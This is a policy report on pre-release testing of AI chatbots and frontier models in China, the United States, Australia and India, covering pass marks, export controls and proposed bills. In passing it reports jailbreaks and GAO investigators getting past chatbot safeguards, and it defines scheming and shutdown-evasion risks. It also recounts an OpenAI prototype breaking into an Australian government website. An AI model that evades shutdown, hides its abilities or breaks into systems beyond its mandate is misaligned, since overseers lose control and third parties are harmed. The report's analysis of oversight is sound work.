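Bit Wise's sources disagreed about step 3. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only pass documents on. The CAC has not published its test questions, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on the content of the chatbots' answers.

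Bit Wise and Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that sells help with filings, give similar lists of what the company hands over:

- an application form and a report on its own safety assessment;
- the agreement that users accept;
- the rules its staff follow when labelling training data;
- its list of blocked words;
- its test questions, including those the chatbot should refuse to answer.

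The safety assessment also covers where the training data came from. Assessors look for licences for open-source data, contracts for purchased data, collection records for data gathered from the web, and users' permission if the company trains on their conversations. The listed materials do not include source code or model weights, so officials appear to rely on black-box access and the company's paperwork.

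Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, notes that lawyers see many firms merely registering their own assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan on chatbots open to the public, since officials test them before launch and can keep them offline. A company cannot formally fail the tests. It adjusts the model and tries again, possibly for a long time, and probably never receives a refusal it could challenge.

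### The pass marks

The test method first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. TC260 is China's standards committee for cybersecurity. The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped to draft it. The main figures survived almost unchanged:

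| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" material |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
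| The model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The current version calls for separate training-data samples for text, images, audio and video. An answer is acceptable if it shows none of 31 listed risks. The assessor draws the 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and draws each set of 300 from a bank of at least 500. The company writes these banks itself and should update them monthly. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

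The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes or rewrites it. If the filters work, users should see fewer bad answers than the one in ten the standard allows.

The 2025 standard changed the status of the numbers. It puts the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark in its main part, but the other pass marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Companies would be unwise to treat the appendix marks as optional, since the standard exists partly to support the filing and Tech Jacks Solutions still listed them all as thresholds in May 2026.

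### Just above and just below

Suppose a company tests three versions of a chatbot, using the minimum samples.

| | First version | More cautious version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000 (at least 900) | 899 | 930 | 904 |
| Refusals out of 300 it should refuse (at least 285) | 285 | 291 | 286 |
| Refusals out of 300 it should answer (at most 15) | 9 | 18 | 15 |
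| Result | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The first version fails by one answer, although a different random draw of questions could have reversed the result. The company retrains it to be more careful, and the second version then refuses too many harmless questions. The third version passes on all three counts. Under the 2025 standard, missing one mark makes the whole output safety item non-compliant, but the standard does not set an overall result for the service. The 2024 document let a company report that it had "partially met" the requirements and explain how it would fix the rest. Under both documents, the CAC decides whether to accept the filing.

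The pass marks apply to totals, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one area. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, of which about 25 would turn up in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 25 badly would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test has the same problem. A bank of 500 might contain 20 questions on one forbidden subject, and a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12 and still pass, because it is allowed to answer up to 15 questions it should refuse. A minimum score for each risk would fix this, though the company would need more questions on each risk to measure the scores reliably.

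As with driving scenarios, a good score means less if the company trained the model on the same questions. The standard suggests training the model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, but does not require companies to keep the final test questions separate from the training questions. The officials' unpublished questions are a useful check on the company's scores.

### What the questions are about

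The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or violence. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven the rights of other people. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply mainly to sensitive uses such as medical information.

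Regulators require more questions about the risks they consider most important. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. The first group has eight risks, so at least 400 of the 2,000 questions must concern it. Only one risk explicitly mentions damage to a person's physical or mental health, and the minimum for it is only 20 questions. No question has to test whether the system stays within its assigned task or whether a person can stop it.

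The list does not define "harming the national image", and each company writes its own instructions for recognising the risks, so two companies could score the same answer differently.

China limits how often a chatbot may refuse to answer, so a company cannot avoid political trouble by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot asked about a soldier whom the state honours as a martyr normally has to reply, and the reply must not harm the national image. The limit protects users from chatbots that refuse too many questions, but it also pushes developers to train their models to give acceptable answers. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) criticises the way political requirements increasingly shape the design of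 AI systems.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these dangers. The 2025 standard omits the warning and doesn't require any of its question banks to cover these dangers specifically. A company could file a model without measuring whether it helps people make a weapon, unless officials ask about this on their own initiative.

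The 2025 standard also adds a section on models that run on a phone or other device, where the company cannot monitor every conversation. These models need a keyword filter and safety logs on the device, and must receive security updates when the device connects to the internet. A phone that stays offline could therefore keep an outdated filter. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 included three services that run on phones.

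The same notice listed one service in the category of human-like interaction, which covers chatbots that simulate human behaviour. Separate interim measures for such services took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. They fill a gap in the general standard, which lets guardians limit children's use of a chatbot but has no risk category for adults who become emotionally dependent on one.

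Chatbots also change after filing. The standard requires companies to repeat their own assessment after "important" updates but does not define "important". Tech Jacks Solutions says material changes to the model, its training data or the scope of the service may require a new or amended filing. For example, Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to extend its Apple Intelligence service to iPads and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A regulator can notice an extension to new devices much more easily than a retrained model behind the same app.

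The CAC relies partly on the public to find such problems. Live applications must prominently display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use. In June 2026 the CAC opened a channel for complaints about AI applications, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a Special Reporting Area*. Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That figure covers violations in general, so it doesn't show how many companies skipped filing.

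### Benefits and costs

The clearest achievement of China's testing is that officials see a chatbot before the public does and can insist on changes. Bit Wise found that they stay in contact with the company afterwards. China could extend the procedure to other dangers by adding questions, although testing for weapons knowledge would require different expertise from checking political content.

The burden of filing is mostly time and labour. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that a filing takes three to six months, after one to three months of consultation. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing claims to give companies individual guidance and to have cut its average to two months. Bit Wise suggested that the process might lead some companies to sell to businesses instead of the public, or to launch abroad while they wait. One lawyer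 said in 2024 that the regulator, the CAC, was struggling with the number of applications and was considering a thorough review only for high-risk models. The number of filed services has since grown more than sixfold from the 190 that Bit Wise counted in August 2024.

The standard's English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce its stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. Their doubt is most plausible for the duties that companies carry out alone, such as sampling the training data and retesting an updated model. Officials can question a chatbot through a test account, but they cannot tell from its answers whether anyone read the 4,000 sampled items.

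## The United States in 2026: voluntary tests that came to work like approval

In China, a filing rule that looked undemanding became a test that companies must pass before launch. The United States moved in a similar direction in 2026, but without a filing rule or published pass marks. Developers agreed to let the government test their models, and on 2 June President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Within four weeks, the government had forced one developer to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to postpone a public release.

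### The test agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main AI testing unit, according to Gizmodo. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

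NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes how the tests work. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) reduced or removed. This lets testers learn what the model can do, rather than mostly how well its refusals hold up. Assessors from other agencies may take part, and they give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems.

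CAISI said its findings were meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". It announced no pass mark and claimed no power to delay a release. The White House was already considering a wider review. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that examining a model without consequences would not be meaningful oversight. She also doubted that CAISI was independent, because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

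### The order of 2 June

Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems by itself. The White House opposed the company's plan to share a preview with another 70 organisations, and officials drafted an order on testing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but backed out a few hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Those concerns seem to have changed the order little, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

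The text of Executive Order 14409, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up this procedure:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
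2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Like most executive orders, it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not rely on it to challenge the NSA director's decision.

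The benchmarks only identify the models that the government should examine. The order does not define a result that would count against release, so a developer could learn that its model was covered and still not know whether the government considered it safe to sell.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

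The government's reasons are still unclear. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that in the letter, which Reuters obtained, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon had taken safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

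Anthropic distinguished universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. It said the government had verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Outsiders cannot check this account because the government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

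The choice of criterion would have decided the case. If any jailbreak disqualifies a model, then by Anthropic's account no current model can pass, because every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks. If only a universal jailbreak disqualifies a model, Fable passed on the evidence then available, since nobody had found one. A sensible rule might lie in between and disqualify a model if a jailbreak gives users a dangerous ability that they could not already get elsewhere. The comparison with GPT-5.5 would then be the main evidence. The government has not said which rule it applied, if any.

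Even a published NSA threshold would not have settled the dispute over Fable, because the order's benchmarks measure what a model can do, and the dispute was about whether users could get around Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic had also been through the kind of testing the government wanted. It says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and private testers helped its staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. That cooperation gave the company no legal protection, whereas Scherer's proposal would have reduced liability for developers that passed its review.

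Nearly three weeks later, after private talks, the Commerce Department let Fable return. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, says the restored version had new guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models.

### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who was taking part. It said officials had asked for a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available quickly. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center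 for American Progress, collects these statements.

The public therefore waited at least 12 days. Londoño complains that no outsider knows what made GPT-5.6 or Fable too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

These events took place before the procedure in the order existed. The agencies still had until the beginning of August to design it.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but did not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went over it with companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework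 under wraps*, 2026). The testing standards are classified, and the White House announced no agreements after the meeting (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The table applies the five questions from the start of the report to the order and CAISI's agreements.

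| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests, and where? | CAISI, with assessors from other agencies, sometimes on classified systems. The NSA director decides which models are covered. | Who runs the new hacking tests, and how many people examine each model |
| What are the criteria? | Advanced hacking ability | The benchmarks, the threshold, and any result that would count against release |
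| What must the developer disclose? | It may give access to the model for up to 30 days, and often supplies CAISI with a version with weaker safeguards or none | Whether the government also expects weights, source code, training data or the company's own test results |
| What happens without clearance? | The order sets no penalty | When the government would use export controls or another power, and how a company could appeal |
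| What happens when the model changes? | CAISI can also test models after release | Whether an update needs a new review |

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. These reasons are much weaker for the pass criteria and don't apply to the rules on appeals. China publishes its pass marks but keeps its officials' own questions secret.

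In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also published test results but withheld its prompts. It had covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours each and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO responded to the companies' objections, which they could not have argued in public if the results had been classified, and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products.

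### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety principles that he called "morally binding". The Associated Press (AP) reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

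Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in October to recommend how the government should oversee AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so its report is due in mid-February 2027. The report will cover subjects including standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

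So far the force has concentrated on what happens after something goes wrong. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the force was considering whether to make developers report incidents. He cited Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Mandatory reporting would help the government learn about such failures sooner, but a developer could still release a model without review. Stan reports that participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

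The force also gives influence to two people who have publicly attacked Anthropic. Emil Michael, a defence official, will build the reporting system, and Sacks leads the group of presidential science advisers that will write a study of AI risks for the force. They may still judge the company fairly, but they would find it difficult to show this without published criteria.

### Cooperation or licensing

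The administration calls its system voluntary. No statute requires developers to submit their models, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On this reading, OpenAI agreed to a request, and the Commerce Department used a separate power to keep a dangerous tool from foreign spies. BGR considers a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

The Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, but both call the result licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every later developer, so OpenAI could not treat the government's request as optional. It accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. Its main worry is that a president could use secret decisions to reward allies and punish enemies, for example by naming the Republican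 National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

Londoño dislikes pre-approval in general, but considers the current practice worse in some ways than an "FDA for AI". The FDA must decide on technical grounds, within powers that Congress defined, and companies can appeal its decisions, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

He also claims that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had taken part in testing. A developer could more reasonably conclude that undergoing the tests is not enough, and that it should find out what the White House thinks before launching. OpenAI's actions were consistent with that conclusion. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before it announced GPT-5.6, though it may have had other reasons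 for doing so.

British experience gives the critics some support. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Companies may have several reasons for refusing a foreign government, but the contrast with their cooperation in the United States is what one would expect if they cooperate more readily with a government that can shut them down.

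The United States still does not license AI models, so a developer may lawfully release one without permission. But in the summer of 2026, the largest developers had reason to act as if they needed permission. Two cases within a month do not prove that this will last, and the secrecy of the August framework makes it hard to tell whether later releases have followed the same pattern.

Secrecy can also make a justified decision look like retaliation. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to prevent their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers therefore saw the export controls as further punishment, according to Kahn. Others thought Anthropic had invited them by saying Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. A published standard, applied in the same way to GPT-5.5, would have helped show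 who was right.

Both think tanks want Congress to write the rules, and several bills would make government testing law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Londoño wants limits that apply only to significant risks.

### An evaluator with few resources

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). If CAISI did its first 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, it averaged about two a month. At that rate, its present budget would allow a little over $400,000 per evaluation, even if it spent nothing on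 research or standards.

Time and money are both scarce. Ten people working full time for the order's 30 days would have about 1,700 hours to examine a model. Anthropic's testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before somebody reported the jailbreak that alarmed the government. A small team can measure some of a model's abilities in a month, but it cannot show that nobody will get past the safeguards.

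CAISI has also lost leaders. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, The Daily Signal reports. Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has since also served as its acting director. In June, CAISI was told to stop publishing its reviews of models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarises. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

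Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and prominence. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress its findings. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice as long as the centre publishes nothing.

The order gives the most important decision to the NSA, which has far more people than CAISI. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint publicly funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on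 developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

An extra assessor would take time and money, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes, but it would relieve the shortage of testers and give the government a second opinion on its benchmarks. Developers and the public would still need a published account of which results can delay a release.

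## Proposals to make government testing a condition of release

Congress could replace the informal requests of 2026 with a legal duty. In September 2025, before the dispute over Fable began, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would forbid developers to release the most powerful models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Developers and foreign governments have since proposed other plans. None of these proposals was law at the beginning of December 2026.

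### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The energy secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the computing used to train a model is easier to observe than the model's abilities, but that better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing. A dangerous model trained with slightly fewer operations would not be covered until Congress acted.

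The Energy Department, which already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its staff would run standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes:

- loss of control, for example when a system subverts a shutdown mechanism or pursues goals its designers did not intend;
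- scheming, which means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding what the system can do;
- the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

Testers could put a model in charge of a simulated power station and watch whether it evades an order to shut down, but they could not measure its effect on the labour market before release, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it. The definition of loss of control is also very broad. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator has set a limit of 100, so the department would have to decide which failures matter.

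Developers would have to give the department any materials it requested and needed for the programme. These could include the code, training data, weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its architecture and training. An EU notified body can see the weights only after exhausting other reasonable means of checking compliance, whereas the department could ask for them from the start.

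Developers may sell a covered system, publish it as open source or otherwise give outsiders access to it only if they are taking part in the programme and have supplied what the department asked for. The fine for breaking these rules is at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update says this would hurt even the largest companies, which seems doubtful at the minimum rate. A year of fines would come to $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

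The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a model that had done badly in every test, as long as the developer had taken part in the testing. The department would give the developer a formal report but would have no duty to publish it, so customers might never learn the result. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not specify how much a developer must do to count as participating. Developers might release a model as soon as they had delivered the materials, or the department might hold up the release by asking for more.

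These gaps make more sense if the programme is meant to gather evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, predicted that the programme would turn into active regulation anyway and noted that the bill provides no new money.

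Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, thinks testing before release is important but insufficient. He wants lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm after release, which the bill lacks.

### OpenAI's plan: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models be required to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. The paper is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. CAISI would examine a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

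This makes the rule only as strong as CAISI's capacity, as Khan (2026) argues in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Suppose CAISI can test two models a month, the law gives it 30 days for each, and developers submit six models in three months. If two arrive every month, CAISI tests them all. If one arrives in the first month, four in the second and one in the third, two are released untested, even though CAISI used only half its capacity in the other months. Bursts like this are plausible because rivals often release models in response to one another. A developer that feared the result could also choose to submit its model in a busy month.

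If the law made developers wait instead, the same burst would delay some models, but all would be tested. Khan suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline would lead to a time-limited extension. She expects expert staff and classified computers to be the main constraint, because running a finished model costs little compared with training it.

Khan accepts that there is value in not having a single government censor between a company and its customers. She thinks publicity before release and liability afterwards are a workable way to handle most risks. But she worries about catastrophes, because damages paid after a biological attack would not undo it.

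OpenAI's plan has one penalty for going without a test, which is that federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This ban would presumably cover a model released untested because CAISI ran out of time, so a developer that wanted federal customers would have a reason to wait.

The plan would also replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal one. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI's test methods existed, there would be a period with neither.

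Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a stricter one, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. Independent evaluators would review developers' own tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft inspections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

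### Australia and India

Australia's plan came after an OpenAI model, a prototype still in training, broke into an Australian government website that held health statistics. The break-in happened in June 2026, but OpenAI told the government only in September, by writing to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

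On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, manage serious risks, maintain security controls, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

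According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account, the announcement came without a draft law, a start date or a threshold for which companies it would cover. Companies would have to allow an evaluation, but the government has not said whether it must happen before release or whether a bad result would keep a model out of Australia. The plan could become anything from a right to inspect models to a licensing requirement.

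A parliamentary committee has since recommended in its final report that evaluators be embedded in the laboratories with "employee-like access" to systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Such an evaluator could follow a model throughout its training. A test just before release would have come too late for the OpenAI model, which broke into the website before anyone had released it. Laboratories that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would depend heavily on other countries' evaluators. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, has asked where the country will find qualified people and how anyone will know they can do the job.

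The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a criminal offence of failure to prevent harm. According to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026), a company could commit the offence by creating a model and not taking reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm. The committee's recommendations do not change the law, and the government had aimed to introduce its legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing ABC News.

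India is at an earlier stage. On 16 November Akila News, a Gujarati-language outlet, reported that the central government was considering making security tests compulsory for advanced models before public release. The electronics and information technology ministry was expected to publish a consultation paper in December and allow about 60 days for comments. Sector regulators might add rules for banking, stock markets and telecommunications, and the government might take legislation forward in Parliament's budget session. On 8 October the minister had promised the paper within a month, but it was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

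India's cybersecurity agency has published 107 pages of guidelines for auditing AI systems. They bind only the auditors on the agency's official list, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*, so developers have no legal duty to follow them.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Testing | Could a bad result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Bill before the US Senate | By the Energy Department, before release | No |
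| OpenAI | Company proposal | By CAISI, before release, unless it misses the deadline | No |
| Anthropic | Company proposal | By the developer, with independent review | Yes |
| Australia | Government announcement | Independent, at a stage not yet specified | Undecided |
| India | Plan reported in the press | Before release, by a body not yet named | Undecided |

### The case for approval

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell describe approval as a licence that depends on required experiments. Advocates of an "FDA for AI" want release to depend on the results of these experiments, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would only require developers to carry them out.

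Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. He compares AI to medicines, nuclear energy and cars, although American carmakers certify their own vehicles. He makes a stronger argument from the White House's decision to act against Fable but leave GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, on sale. A statute could at least require officials to apply the same test to both.

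Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. He would let defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, and he wants evaluations to be as transparent as practical. He also wants reviewers to keep checking the model after release, because he thinks a finding of safety may prove wrong.

The AI Now Institute, in its study of the FDA as a model for AI, emphasised that approval also requires companies to produce information they might otherwise never gather. The FDA has cleared AI devices without prospective trials, which suggests that a regulator gets such evidence only if it insists on it.

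### Objections and replies

A general-purpose model has no single use for a regulator to approve. Carpenter and Ezell list the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about possible harms among the reasons why approval fits frontier AI badly. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that safety depends largely on how people use a model. For example, a model drafting a persuasive e-mail has no information about whether the sender will use it for marketing or phishing.

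Supporters of approval can reply that the review would cover only a few severe dangers. Testers don't need to know who will use a model to find out whether it gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. The reply is weaker for hacking, because finding a flaw in a hospital's software also helps the people who want to repair it. Sexton's idea of giving defenders early access suits this case better than simply approving or rejecting the model. Khan adds that a narrow review would leave out privacy, discrimination and fraud, so other laws would still have to deal with them.

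Review may also be too slow. Sexton concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months. Starting earlier would help. The duties in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill begin when a developer takes steps towards a training run, so testers could prepare while the model was still in training. They would still have to repeat some tests on the finished model, because its abilities might have changed.

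Critics also fear political favouritism. Sexton admits that giving release decisions to the executive branch invites interference by this White House or a later one. He proposes a predictable process that relies on evidence and treats developers equally. Anthropic also wants safeguards against misuse of the power to block. But a fair process would not protect developers if officials could bypass it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill leaves export controls untouched, so a developer could complete every test and still receive a letter like the one that took Fable offline. OpenAI's plan would create no new veto, but it too would leave export controls in place. A law meant to end arbitrary decisions would also have to limit these older powers.

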